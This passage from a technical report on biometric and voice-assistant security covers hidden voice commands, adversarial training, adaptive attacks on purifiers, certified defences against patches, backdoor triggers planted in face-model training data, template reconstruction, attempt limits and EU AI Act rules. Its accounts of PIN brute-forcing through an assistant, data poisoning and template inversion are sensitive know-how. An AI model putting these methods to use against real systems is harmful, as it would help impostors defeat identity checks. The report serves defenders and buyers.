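| Matching the wake word to a resident | Up to 80% with a good copy of the voice | Some false rejections; guests cannot use it |
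| Spoken four-digit PIN, three tries | At most 0.03% by guessing; up to 80% if the attacker knows the PIN | A few seconds, and saying the PIN aloud |
| Approval on an unlocked phone | Near zero unless the attacker controls the phone or the resident approves by mistake | Having the phone at hand |
| No unlocking by voice | Zero by this route | Using a key, keypad or app |

The limit of three tries is essential. Sugawara and colleagues tested a popular August smart lock that allowed unlimited PIN guesses through Google Assistant. Each guess took about 13 seconds, so a program using a synthetic voice could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs in 36 hours. The lock also accepted single-digit PINs, and the program could try all of those in just over two minutes. Alexa, by contrast, required the user to open a phone app after three wrong attempts.

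Even with a limit, a spoken PIN is weak protection because anyone in the room can hear it, and so can a malicious app with microphone access. Approval on an unlocked phone is much safer, provided the phone's assistant cannot give the approval itself.

In most homes, it makes sense to let voice commands lock the door but not unlock it. A false command to lock is usually only a nuisance, and most people can use a key or an app when they come home. For someone who may depend on voice control because they cannot easily use their hands, the speaker could accept an unlock command only when a registered phone or watch is close to the door, and send an alert each time the door opens. This is weaker than requiring deliberate approval, because a hidden command could still work while the resident is in the hall, but it would stop one given while they are asleep upstairs.

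The rule also has to cover every other way into the house. In the 2019 tests, unlocking the front door required a PIN, but opening a garage door often did not. A routine called "I'm home" might switch off the alarm and unlock the door in one step.

An installer can test most of a device's exposure to hidden commands without a laser or an ultrasonic loudspeaker. Someone whose voice is not enrolled on the device asks it aloud to unlock the door, open the garage, switch off the alarm and run each saved routine. If any of these works without a second check, a hidden command could do the same, and the installer should change the permission before trying to protect the microphone.

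## Hardening the models, their training data and the stored templates

A rule that a voice alone cannot unlock a door limits the damage when someone fools the speech model. Makers can also try to make the model harder to fool, keep attackers away from its training data and protect the templates it produces. Operators seldom do this work themselves, but they have to judge vendors' claims about it.

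### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights until the loss, a number that is large when the model is badly wrong, is small on the training examples. Adversarial training aims for a small loss on the most damaging altered version of each example. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes this as a minimum over a maximum. For a model f with weights w, the task is to

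minimise over w: average of [maximum over permitted δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)]

where x is a training example, y is the correct answer and δ is the attacker's change. At each step, the trainer attacks the current model to find a harmful δ for each picture, then adjusts the weights so that the altered picture gets the right answer. The new weights have new weaknesses, so the trainer has to attack again at the next step. If an attack step takes as long as an ordinary training step, a ten-step attack makes training 11 times as slow.

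Nobody can calculate the true maximum for a large network. The model therefore learns to resist the best attack the trainer could run, and a stronger one may still succeed.

A recent test on faces shows how much this can help. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, used an image generator to change a person's apparent age, pose or lighting slightly until a matcher no longer recognised them. They trained existing face models on such pictures, using three attack steps for each, and then tested the models with 30-step white-box attacks. These are the results for one model on 216 pairs of photographs:

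| Strength of the edit | Recognised by the original model | Recognised after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 93.5% | 97.7% |
| 1.5 | 83.8% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 84.3% |
| 3 | 39.5% | 50.7% |

At strength 2, the training nearly halved the share of people who escaped recognition. At strength 3, about half still escaped, although human viewers also found the faces much harder to recognise. On a second collection of photographs, the gain at strength 3 was less than one percentage point.

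Training each model took four days on eight graphics processors, and the researchers needed several runs to find good settings. Preparing the pictures took about nine more processor-days, but this only had to be done once. A commercial vendor can easily afford this much computing, and the finished model runs as fast as before.

The test has important limitations for a buyer. Shapira and colleagues set the false match rate at 1 in 100, which is 100 times NIST's limit. They altered image files rather than real faces. They also tested only attempts to avoid recognition, so the results don't show how well the models would resist impersonation.

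Adversarial training did not reduce ordinary accuracy in this case, but it often does. Kilany and Mahfouz report that it did so for two other face models, ArcFace and CosFace. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a similar loss on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Using a stronger attack during training cut one method's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.1% to 77.6%, while its accuracy under a standard set of attacks rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%. A vendor that trains against ever stronger attacks can therefore make its system much less accurate in ordinary use while barely improving its security.

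Training against one kind of attack can also leave a model weaker against another. Shapira and colleagues tested an older defence that trains the matcher on faces with adversarial patches. Under their strongest edits, the defence lowered recognition from 39.5% to 35.4%. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) similarly warns about training on a single attack and describes remedies such as mixing several attacks or varying their strength. A buyer should ask which attacks the vendor used in training and insist on test results against other attacks.

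The same formula applies to speech models, with a limit on how loud the changes can be. But an attack played through a loudspeaker has to survive echoes and noise, so the trainer should search for changes that still work under those conditions. With ten attack steps and 20 simulated rooms, each recording needs 200 extra runs of the model. Training on ordinary noisy recordings takes much less computation but is a poor substitute, because random noise rarely pushes the score in the worst direction. Gains in the robustness of face models are not evidence that a speech model resists hidden commands.

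### Purifiers, detectors and attackers who know about them

A vendor that doesn't want to retrain its model can put a filter in front of it. A purifier tries to remove the attacker's changes by blurring or compressing the picture, or by adding noise and having an image generator restore the face. A detector tries to recognise and reject altered pictures. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a combination that purifies only the pictures the detector flags, which avoids damaging genuine pictures and turning away honest users.

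Both can work well against an attacker who doesn't know about them. In an adaptive attack, however, the attacker includes the defence in the search. If g is the purifier, d is the detector's suspicion score and D is the level that raises an alarm, the attacker looks for a change δ so that

similarity(f(g(x + δ)), t) ≥ T and d(x + δ) < D

The attacker follows the slopes of the whole system, not just those of the matcher. Some purifiers make this harder but not impossible. For example, image compression rounds its values, so most tiny changes have no effect and the slope is zero, but the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes. If the purifier adds random noise, the attacker can average the slopes over many random draws.

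Such methods have defeated many defences. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on hiding slopes useful to an attacker. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, wrote that most defences without a mathematical guarantee had failed against strong enough attackers.

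Shapira and colleagues' results show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They attacked a second face model with DiffPrivate, an attack they had not used in training, at its highest strength:

| Model attacked | How the attacker prepared the pictures | Still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | On that model | 38.0% |
| Adversarially trained model | On the original model | 88.9% |
| Adversarially trained model | On the trained model itself | 50.0% |

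The defence appears to gain 51 percentage points against an attacker who is unaware of it, but only 12 against one who can study it. The researchers tested DiffPure, a purifier that adds noise and then restores the face, only against unaware attackers. It raised recognition by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points against the researchers' own attack. An attacker who doesn't know about DiffPure could still defeat it by choosing a different kind of edit.

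A buyer can spot some weak evaluations without being an expert. If the laboratory lets the attacker change the picture without limit, the attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the picture with one of the victim. If it fails, the laboratory's search is faulty. A white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, should also do at least as well as one prepared on another model. If it does worse, the defence is probably hiding the slopes that the attack follows, and the laboratory needs a better attack.

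Purifiers and detectors stop some attackers who use published tools without adapting them. But when deciding whether a product passes, the buyer should count only how well these defences perform under adaptive attack.

### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds even if someone invents a better attack. Instead of classifying a picture once, the system makes many copies, adds different random noise to each and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change smaller than R can alter that answer:

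R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The result holds because a change that is small compared with the noise barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change which answer is most common.

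With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image values. A 112 × 112 colour image has 37,632 values, so changing each by 2/255 gives a size of about 1.5. Even the nearly invisible attack from the start of the report is therefore outside the guarantee.

Patterned spectacles are much further outside it. If a pattern changes 6% of the values, or about 2,258, by 0.5 each, its size is

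√2,258 × 0.5 ≈ 24

which is about 37 times R. More noise would increase R, but with the same probabilities σ would have to be about 18.5. As the image values run only from 0 to 1, no face would remain visible.

The guarantee also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of pictures at R = 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered pictures. At R = 3, these figures fell to 12% and 44%. The results are from 2019, but the formula still limits the guarantees possible with smoothing.

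*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applied the same formula to changes in facial attributes instead of individual pixels. These are closer to how a face might really change, but the guarantee again covers only changes within a certain radius. Kim and colleagues also tested their generated faces on a face model with a mathematical guarantee against small changes and still found weaknesses. This doesn't disprove the guarantee, because a newly generated face is not a small change to an existing picture.

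### Guarantees against patches

A guarantee against patches holds however much the attacker changes the pixels, provided the changes stay within a limited area, so it suits stickers better than smoothing does. The defender prepares a set of masks that each blank out part of the picture, so that at least one fully covers the patch wherever it is.

PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, applies the masks in pairs and returns an answer that stays the same whichever second mask is added to the first. If the model gives the right answer for a clean picture under every pair of masks, adding a patch can't make PatchCleanser return a wrong one. If the first mask covers the patch, the model gives the right answer under every second mask. If the first mask misses the patch, the model may give a wrong answer, but some second mask will cover the patch and restore the right one, so the wrong answer can't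 stay the same under every second mask.

The certified share is the proportion of test pictures for which the defence can guarantee the right answer against any single patch of the stated size:

| Pictures | Patch, as share of the picture | Method | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2% | PatchCleanser | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 2% | CertMask | 75.5% |
| Traffic signs | 2.4% | PatchCleanser, two ordinary models | 1.7% and 4.8% |
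| Traffic signs | 2.4% | PatchCleanser, the same two designs trained on masked pictures | 53.5% and 60.0% |

The first two rows come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which proposes the second method. The others come from *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026). The traffic sign results show that a good figure on one kind of picture can be almost worthless as a guide to another unless the maker trains the model on masked examples.

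CertMask's 75.5% is the best figure here, but it needs an independent check. The method saves time by applying one mask at a time and making sure that exactly k masks cover any patch. If the answers disagree and one appears exactly k times, the method returns that one. Otherwise it returns the majority answer. Suppose there are 36 masks, k is 6, and the six masks that cover the patch produce the right answer. If the patch makes 29 of the other 30 produce the same wrong answer, while the last produces the right one, the right answer has seven votes and the wrong one has 29. No answer has exactly six votes, so the method returns the wrong answer. A guarantee has to cover such a patch even if it might be hard to make. Until someone closes this apparent gap, PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure.

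PatchCleanser is slow, however. The traffic sign experiment ran the model once for every pair of its 36 masks, including each mask paired with itself, which made 36 × 37/2 = 666 runs per picture. If each run took 5 milliseconds, a traveller at a gate would wait more than three seconds for this check alone.

A certified share measured in a laboratory also doesn't mean that the system can certify the picture in front of the camera. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking methods can never certify a picture if a patch has already changed the model's answer. The paper's own method certified 35.1% of such pictures on ImageNet, for a patch covering about 0.5% of the image. The paper also reports that neither of the two leading methods it compared could certify any picture against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels, which together cover about 9% of the image. An attacker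 could exploit that limit without special skill by wearing a sticker on each cheek.

It is easier to guarantee an alarm than a right answer, because the system only has to detect that masking part of the picture changes the result. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a method that could certify almost all the pictures it classified correctly, against patches covering about 2% of the picture. Such alarms could suit a staffed border desk, where an officer can investigate them.

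None of these patch tests used a face matcher. Spectacle frames may cover only 6.5% of a picture, but a rectangle around them might cover a quarter of it, including both eyes. A mask that large would remove much of what the matcher needs to tell people apart. A vendor that advertises certified protection should therefore state the shape, size and number of patches it covers, and give the face-matching error rates at the threshold used in operation.

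### Triggers hidden in the training data

All the defences so far assume that the model's maker trained it honestly on sound data. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data so that the model learns a secret rule along with its normal task. The poisoned pictures might show different people in the same unusual spectacles, all labelled as one person. The model learns to treat the spectacles, called the trigger, as strong evidence of that person's identity. Anyone who later wears the spectacles gets an embedding close to that person's and may be accepted as that person.

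The attacker doesn't need a victim who appears in the training data. If the trigger dominates the embedding, two strangers who wear it will have similar embeddings. An accomplice could enrol while wearing the spectacles, and everyone with a similar pair could then use the account.

Ordinary tests, however large, don't detect the attack because the test pictures don't contain the trigger. The false match rate (FMR) can be one in a million for people without the spectacles and close to 100% for people wearing them. Some attacks even keep the correct labels on the poisoned pictures, so checking the labels doesn't reveal them.

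In 2021, Emily Wenger and colleagues published an early test of triggers that people wore. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with seven different objects, and found that the attack could be highly successful if the object was in the right place on the face. Four leading defences designed for digitally added triggers were ineffective against the worn ones.

More recent work has tried to find the poisoned pictures and repair them. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, asked five commercial models that can describe pictures, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to look for suspicious stickers, make-up and other signs of manipulation. If at least three of the five flagged a picture, the system treated it as poisoned. The researchers tested 100 pictures from each of two face collections:

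| Collection | Poisoned pictures found | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 10 of 10 | 5 of 90 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 17 of 17 | 1 of 83 |

Even if the 27 poisoned pictures were independent, finding all of them would not rule out a true miss rate of about 10%. At the PubFig rate, a training set of a million clean pictures would produce about 56,000 false alarms. Sending the whole set to four outside companies would also be slow and raise privacy problems. The models were told to look for accessories that seemed digitally inserted, so they might miss poisoned pictures of people photographed in real spectacles.

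The repair step is less convincing. It changes a flagged picture until a separate classifier, trained only on clean data, gives the correct name. Wahida and colleagues report that this worked every time. But the procedure is almost the same as an adversarial attack, and with the large changes they allowed, it could probably make the classifier produce any chosen name, so the 100% success rate doesn't prove that the repair removed the trigger. The method also needs the correct name in advance, which is what a border gate or bank is trying to establish.

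### What the buyer of a closed model can check

Many backdoor defences examine or retrain the model's internal parts, which is often impractical with a third party's model, as Wahida and colleagues note. A buyer can still ask where the training pictures came from, who could alter them and whether the vendor started from another model. The vendor should keep a digest of each data set and each released model, so that investigators can later determine which ones were used and whether anyone changed them.

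The buyer can also test for simple triggers without examining the model's internals. Suppose 20 unrelated people take turns wearing each of ten objects, such as a pair of spectacles or a hat. Each object gives 190 pairs of different people, or 1,900 pairs in all. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the laboratory would expect 0.19 false matches across the whole test. Two or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time if the comparisons were independent, so the laboratory should investigate any object that produces them. For an identification system, it should also search the enrolled list for each wearer. If the same enrolled person comes up for several unrelated wearers of an object, that object may be a trigger.

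Another check, STRIP, needs only the model's outputs. The tester blends a suspect picture with many others. Blending soon changes the identity the model assigns to a normal face, but a strong trigger may keep producing the same answer. Wahida and colleagues warn that STRIP has trouble with natural-looking triggers and say it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 2%.

None of these tests can clear a model completely, because the number of possible triggers is practically unlimited. For high-value decisions, a buyer could require a match from two models whose makers share neither training data nor a base model. A trigger planted in one should fail on the other, but honest users will be wrongly rejected more often. Asking travellers to take off hats and spectacles is cheaper and removes most wearable triggers, but not make-up.

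### Rebuilding a face from its template

A stolen template is useful to a thief even though it is only a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same face must give similar templates for the matcher to work, so a thief can tell whether a guess is getting closer by comparing its template with the stolen one. Banks avoid this problem with passwords by storing each one as a hash, the output of a one-way calculation that gives a completely different result if even one letter changes.

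A thief who has the template t and a copy of the model f can therefore search for a picture x that gives the highest

similarity(f(x), t)

An image generator keeps the result looking like a face. The thief can instead run the model on public photographs and train a second network to turn templates back into pictures. Guangcan Mai and colleagues did this in 2018 with templates from FaceNet, an older face model. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, about 95% of their reconstructions matched the photograph behind the template, which is closer to the risk at the service that lost the template. At the same rate, about 58% matched a different photograph of the same person, which is closer to the risk at another service that uses the same model. In either case, the thief still has to get the picture past the liveness check or inject it into the system in place of the camera's image.

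Returned scores can reveal a template without a theft. If all embeddings have length 1, the score for an attacker's picture with embedding a is

score = a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + … + a₅₁₂t₅₁₂

Each similarity score gives an attacker one equation with 512 unknowns, the values in the stored template. An attacker who knows the embeddings of 512 suitably different pictures and gets an exact score for each can solve for the whole template. Rounded scores make the result less precise. A partial estimate can be enough to pass, as Kim and colleagues showed with 100 queries.

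Hiding the scores makes this much harder. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the system answers "no match" to nearly every picture of a stranger, so the attacker learns almost nothing. Kim and colleagues link differences in attack success against their robust models to whether the attacker can use the returned scores. However, an attacker who already has one accepted picture can make small changes to it and see when the answer switches. The service should therefore limit the number of comparisons against each template, across all accounts and devices, as well as hiding the scores.

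### Replacing a template when the face stays the same

Unlike a stolen password, a stolen face template may still be useful to an attacker after the bank replaces it. The bank can generate a new template with a different model, but the customer's face stays the same, so a picture rebuilt from the old template may still match the new one. For someone with many photographs online, the theft may add little to what an attacker could already find. It matters more for people who avoid posting pictures, and for anyone whose presence in the database is itself sensitive, such as a person on a watchlist.

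Template protection is meant to make stored data useless on its own and easy to replace. The international standard for it, ISO/IEC 24745, requires that nobody can recover the original face data from a protected template or link one person's protected templates across databases, and that the operator can issue a replacement.

One simple method rotates the template with a secret table of numbers, Q. Rotating two embeddings by the same Q leaves the angle between them unchanged:

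similarity(Qa, Qb) = similarity(a, b)

The matcher is therefore exactly as accurate as before. If a thief copies the rotated templates, the operator can choose a new Q and rotate them again, but a thief who also copies Q can undo the rotation. Using one Q for everyone is risky because an attacker who knows the original and rotated embeddings of 512 suitably different people can calculate it. Each person should have their own secret Q, stored separately from the templates.

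Other methods make different compromises:

| Method | What a thief gets from the central database | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption | Unreadable data | The server has to decrypt templates to compare them, so an intruder there can read them |
| A secret rotation for each person | Rotated templates | The thief may also steal the secrets |
| Comparison of encrypted templates | Unreadable data, even during comparison | More computing; someone must hold the key, and the score may still leak |
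| Local comparison on a phone or card | No templates, because the database holds none | The operator must trust the device, and the method can't search a watchlist |

A face is easier to guess than a long random password, however well the stored template is transformed. A thief who steals everything needed to run the comparison can try public photographs on their own computer, with no limit on tries. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, they need about 10,000 strangers' faces on average to find a match, which is about as much protection as a random four-digit PIN would offer. Keeping the secrets in separate, well-guarded hardware therefore matters more than the choice of transformation.

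Local comparison avoids the central store. The phone compares the face with a template in its own protected memory, then uses its secret key to confirm the result to the bank. A thief has to attack one phone at a time. In its guideline on logging in, NIST prefers local comparison because an attack on a central system can affect many more people. Local comparison doesn't suit remote onboarding, where the bank does not yet have a reason to trust the phone. Anyone who can add their own face to an unlocked phone may also then pass as its owner, so the bank should ask for another check after a new face is enrolled.

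A border agency or police force that has to search a central list can't use local comparison. It should delete captured images and templates as soon as it no longer needs them, and keep the reference photographs separate from the templates. A thief who gets both doesn't need to reconstruct faces from the templates, so no template protection will help.

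## Setting limits, fallbacks and the conditions for going live

Laboratories mostly test matching, liveness detection and morph detection separately, but a traveller has to pass all of them in one visit. An attacker can target whichever is weakest, including the officer who takes over when the automated check rejects a traveller. Before putting a system into service, an operator has to work out how the parts behave together and what happens when they fail.

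### How false rejections add up

Suppose that a gate's matcher rejects 1% of honest travellers, its liveness check rejects 2% and its morph detector flags 0.3%. If these errors are independent, the share of honest travellers turned away is

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.997 ≈ 3.3%

At an airport with 50,000 travellers a day, that is about 1,640 people. The errors may overlap, since bad light can affect both the matcher and the liveness check. If they overlapped completely, the gate would turn away 2%, or 1,000 people.

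The number of officers needed depends on which check failed. If an ordinary rejection takes two minutes to resolve and a morph alarm takes ten, the 1,490 or so ordinary rejections take about 50 hours a day and the 150 morph alarms take 25. The morph detector causes fewer than one referral in ten but a third of the work. If 12% of the day's travellers arrive in the busiest hour, the agency needs nine officers in that hour just to handle people the machine has wrongly stopped.

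Averages can also hide a much higher error rate for one group. NIST's limit on the false match rate (FMR) applies to every demographic group, and its login guideline, SP 800-63B-4, also requires a single fixed threshold. The threshold must therefore be strict enough for the group with the highest FMR, which causes more false rejections for everyone else.

Letting people try again would shorten the queue, but it would also give impostors a second try. If half of those rejected passed on their second try, about 820 would remain.

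### Attack success rates do not multiply

If three layers each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But an attacker who can defeat one layer, for example by injecting video, is more likely than average to defeat the others.

Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 attempts come from skilled attackers and the rest from crude ones:

| Attackers | Attempts | Pass rate at each layer | Attempts that pass all three |
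|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 100 | 90% | 73 |
| Crude | 900 | 1.1% | Almost none |
| Together | 1,000 | 10% | 73, or 7.3% |

Each layer still stops 90% of attempts, as in the simple calculation, but 73 times as many attacks succeed. Testing each layer separately can prove only that at most 10% of these attacks succeed, and only if every attack must get past all three layers.

A laboratory should therefore run each attack against the complete system, with every layer switched on, and count how many attempts succeed. An operator with money for one more layer should choose one that uses different evidence, such as a fingerprint or a registered phone, because a better copy of the victim's face won't help an attacker get past it.

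### How many tries an impostor gets

NIST's guideline sets these upper limits on failed tries at biometric login, and agencies can choose lower ones:

| Limit | Without presentation attack detection (PAD) | With PAD that meets NIST's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive failures before delays begin | 5 | 10 |
| Delay before each later try | At least 30 seconds | At least 30 seconds |
| Consecutive failures before the system disables biometric login | 50 | 100 |

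If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten tries are enough to make an artefact dangerous:

| Tries | Stranger's own face, FMR of 1 in 10,000 | Artefact that succeeds 7% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 100 | 1% | 99.9% |

The delays barely hinder an attacker, who waits only about 45 minutes in total to use all 100 tries. To keep the chance of success over ten tries at 7%, the artefact would have to succeed on only about 0.72% of individual tries, about a tenth of the limit NIST recommends.

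Real tries are unlikely to be independent. At one extreme, 7% of masks always work and the others never do, so an attacker who tries the same mask ten times still has only a 7% chance of success. But an attacker may also learn from each failure, for example by moving to better light or smoothing the edge of the mask. Later tries could then succeed more often than the first, and the chance of success over ten tries would be higher than the 52% calculated for independent tries. An operator can measure the actual chance by having testers use every try the live system allows.

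The limits also count consecutive failures, and NIST recommends ignoring earlier failures once the user logs in successfully. Someone who lives with the victim could therefore make nine attempts a day without ever reaching the limit, if the victim logs in every evening. An operator should keep a separate count of failures over a longer period.

### Why NIST requires something besides a face

NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or a security key, and excludes voice altogether. One reason is that the false match rate doesn't account for active impersonation. Another is that a face is not a secret, since anyone can photograph it. The 52% figure supports the rule. An attacker could otherwise try a copied face against thousands of accounts from anywhere, but the rule means they first have to obtain each victim's device.

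The rule gives less protection against somebody who already has the phone, such as a thief or a partner. The face check may then be the only barrier left, so a strict limit on attempts matters most. NIST also requires a deliberate action, such as pressing a button, because a phone's front camera can capture its owner's face while they are doing something else.

Users must always have a non-biometric alternative. It serves people whom the system keeps rejecting, and it gives everyone another option if an attack forces the operator to switch off face recognition. It also limits the harm when an attacker deliberately fails the biometric check to lock a victim out. For limits on attempts in general, NIST suggests increasingly long waits between attempts, tests to block automated programs, and checks on the location and timing of requests, all of which make such lockouts harder to cause.

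The guideline covers online services, but its reasoning also applies to border gates. At an ordinary gate, the passport serves the same purpose as the registered phone. A contactless gate works without the passport, which is a good reason to set stricter limits there.

### When an officer takes over

An impostor who fails at the gate can still persuade an officer. The total chance of getting through is

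chance at the gate + (chance of referral × chance that the officer accepts)

Suppose that the gate accepts 1% of impostors and refers the rest to officers, who accept 14% of those, as the passport officers in Sydney did with false photographs. About 15% of impostors would then get through (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.14). Reducing the gate's acceptance rate to 0.1% would lower the total only to 14%, while halving the officers' error rate would lower it to 8%. Border officers can also ask questions and inspect the passport, so they may do better than the officers in Sydney, but an agency cannot assume so without testing them.

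Routine also makes officers more likely to miss impostors. If impostors were as common as the ones US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has caught, about 1 in 140,000 travellers, this airport would see one roughly every three days. Over the same three days, the machine would wrongly stop some 4,600 honest people. An officer who has cleared thousands of false alarms has good reason to assume that the next alarm is false too. At a desk where the machine shows a green light before the officer looks up, the same experience encourages the officer to trust the light.

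The officer's screen should show the two photographs side by side and hide the similarity score until the officer has recorded a decision. It should also show the reason for the referral from the start, because an officer who doesn't know that the liveness check raised an alarm may only compare the faces, and a good silicone mask will match.

Attackers may also choose which fallback check they face. Someone with a damaged passport chip might reach a desk where the officer has only the printed photograph to compare. A bank customer who claims to have no camera might reach an agent who asks for a date of birth. After a technical failure, the operator should ask for evidence at least as strong as what it has lost, such as fingerprints, an earlier photograph from the agency's own records or approval on a registered phone.

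The agency can measure how well the fallback works by sending staff through with other people's documents, without telling the officers when. If the officers stop all 60 of 60 testers, the agency can be 95% confident that they accept fewer than about 5% of similar impostors. The test is much fairer if the testers resemble the document holders.

### Planning for an outage

If all the gates fail during the busiest hour, officers have to check 6,000 travellers by hand. At 45 seconds each, that requires 75 staffed desks, whereas nine officers normally handle rejections. Hardly any airport keeps that many officers in reserve, so managers will feel pressure to wave people through. An attacker can benefit from that pressure by causing an outage or waiting for one.

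A border agency has to decide beforehand which checks it will never drop. It could let the queue grow, delay flights and bring in staff from other duties, but still read every passport chip and search the watchlist, using a local copy if the network is down. A bank has an easier choice, because it can postpone large payments for a few hours while letting customers see their balances.

Partial failures are easier to miss than complete ones. If the liveness server doesn't answer in time, a badly designed system may treat the missing result as a pass and go on to the matching step. An attacker could then bypass the liveness check by overloading the server. Before launch, the operator should switch off each component in turn and confirm that the gate stays shut every time.

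### Watching the system after launch

Daily rejection counts are a good way to detect faults. With about 1,640 rejections a day, the count typically varies by about 40 through chance alone, so an extra 150, perhaps caused by a failing lamp or a faulty update, would stand out. Flights and weather make real counts less regular, however. The counts don't reveal successful impersonations, because the system records them as ordinary matches.

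The operator therefore has to attack its own system regularly. Suppose an artefact succeeded 2% of the time before launch, and staff make 30 independent tries with it every month. If the operator investigates whenever three or more succeed, it will notice a rise to 20% in about 96% of months. If the rate hasn't changed, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of months. The tests should include new artefacts as criminals adopt them.

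When somebody discovers a fraud, investigators need to know which software version, threshold and camera the system used, what each check reported and who reviewed the case. They may not have the picture, because NIST requires that a biometric sample used to activate an authenticator be erased immediately after the transaction. This protects users but destroys evidence. An operator can still keep the technical record without the picture, as long as it restricts access to exact scores.

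An incident report should go to the vendor as well as to managers, because the same attack may work against the vendor's other customers. It should also have its own category, because a bank that files a successful face swap under "account fraud" cannot later count how often its face check failed.

### Retesting after an update

A vendor's new model produces different scores, so the old threshold no longer gives the same FMR. A more accurate matcher may also accept more artefacts. The operator should repeat the matching and attack tests before the update goes live, using the same artefacts for both versions, and keep the old version ready in case the update has to be rolled back.

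This is possible only if the contract allows it. Under US federal procurement policy, contracts must let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate an AI system, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal*. The policy also encourages agencies to make vendors reassess their systems and correct changes in performance. For a security system, an operator should go further and forbid the vendor from updating it without notice.

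A certificate can be out of date while still valid. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, now assesses them against the fourth revision of NIST's digital identity guidelines, which adds requirements on injection attacks. Certificates for the third revision remain valid, and holders can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to switch. A buyer should therefore ask which revision a certificate covers.

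### When to switch it off

NIST notes that authenticators usually become easier to attack over time. It requires organisations that use a type it classes as restricted, currently only login codes sent by telephone, to prepare a plan for migrating to another method in case that type becomes unacceptable. Face recognition is not classed as restricted, but an operator would be wise to make the same plan for it.

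The plan should specify what will trigger a withdrawal, because managers will find it hard to agree on a limit while travellers are queuing. These are reasonable starting points:

| What the operator finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| An injection attack that works repeatedly | Closes the affected app or website route the same day |
| An artefact that succeeds more than 10 times in 150 | Puts an officer at every gate until the vendor fixes the fault and a laboratory confirms it |
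| More rejections than staff can check properly | Closes some gates and leaves the threshold alone |
| Software that differs from the tested version | Returns to the tested version |
| A serious weakness that the vendor cannot fix | Retires the system |

Closing gates for an afternoon is unpopular, but loosening the threshold to clear a queue makes it easier for every impostor who arrives that day to get through. Closing the gates also requires officers and desks to process travellers manually, so an agency that has dismissed its desk officers and removed their desks has little choice but to keep the gates open.

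### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most duties in the AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of these systems to declare their accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may use backups or fail-safe plans to make them so. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

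The article sets no maximum success rate for any attack and leaves benchmarks to be developed later. It also doesn't name presentation attacks, although wearing a mask is arguably an attempt to exploit a weakness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. A buyer can't settle a dispute with a vendor by pointing to the word "appropriate", so the contract has to state numerical limits.

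Whether Article 15 applies at all depends on what the gate does. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification but excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The list has separate entries for border control and for examining visa and asylum applications. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) and its page *Migration, asylum and border control management* give examples:

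| Use | Treatment in the Commission's examples |
|---|---|
| A gate compares a face only with the passport chip | Not remote biometric identification |
| The gate also searches a criminal database | Remote biometric identification, so high-risk |
| Border cameras compare live faces with connected databases | High-risk under the border control entry |
| A liveness check forms part of identifying people at a border | May be high-risk |
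| Software checks a travel document for a morph | Outside the border control entry |
| The same check helps decide a visa or asylum application | High-risk |
| A customer logs in to a bank or unlocks a phone | Outside the biometrics entry |

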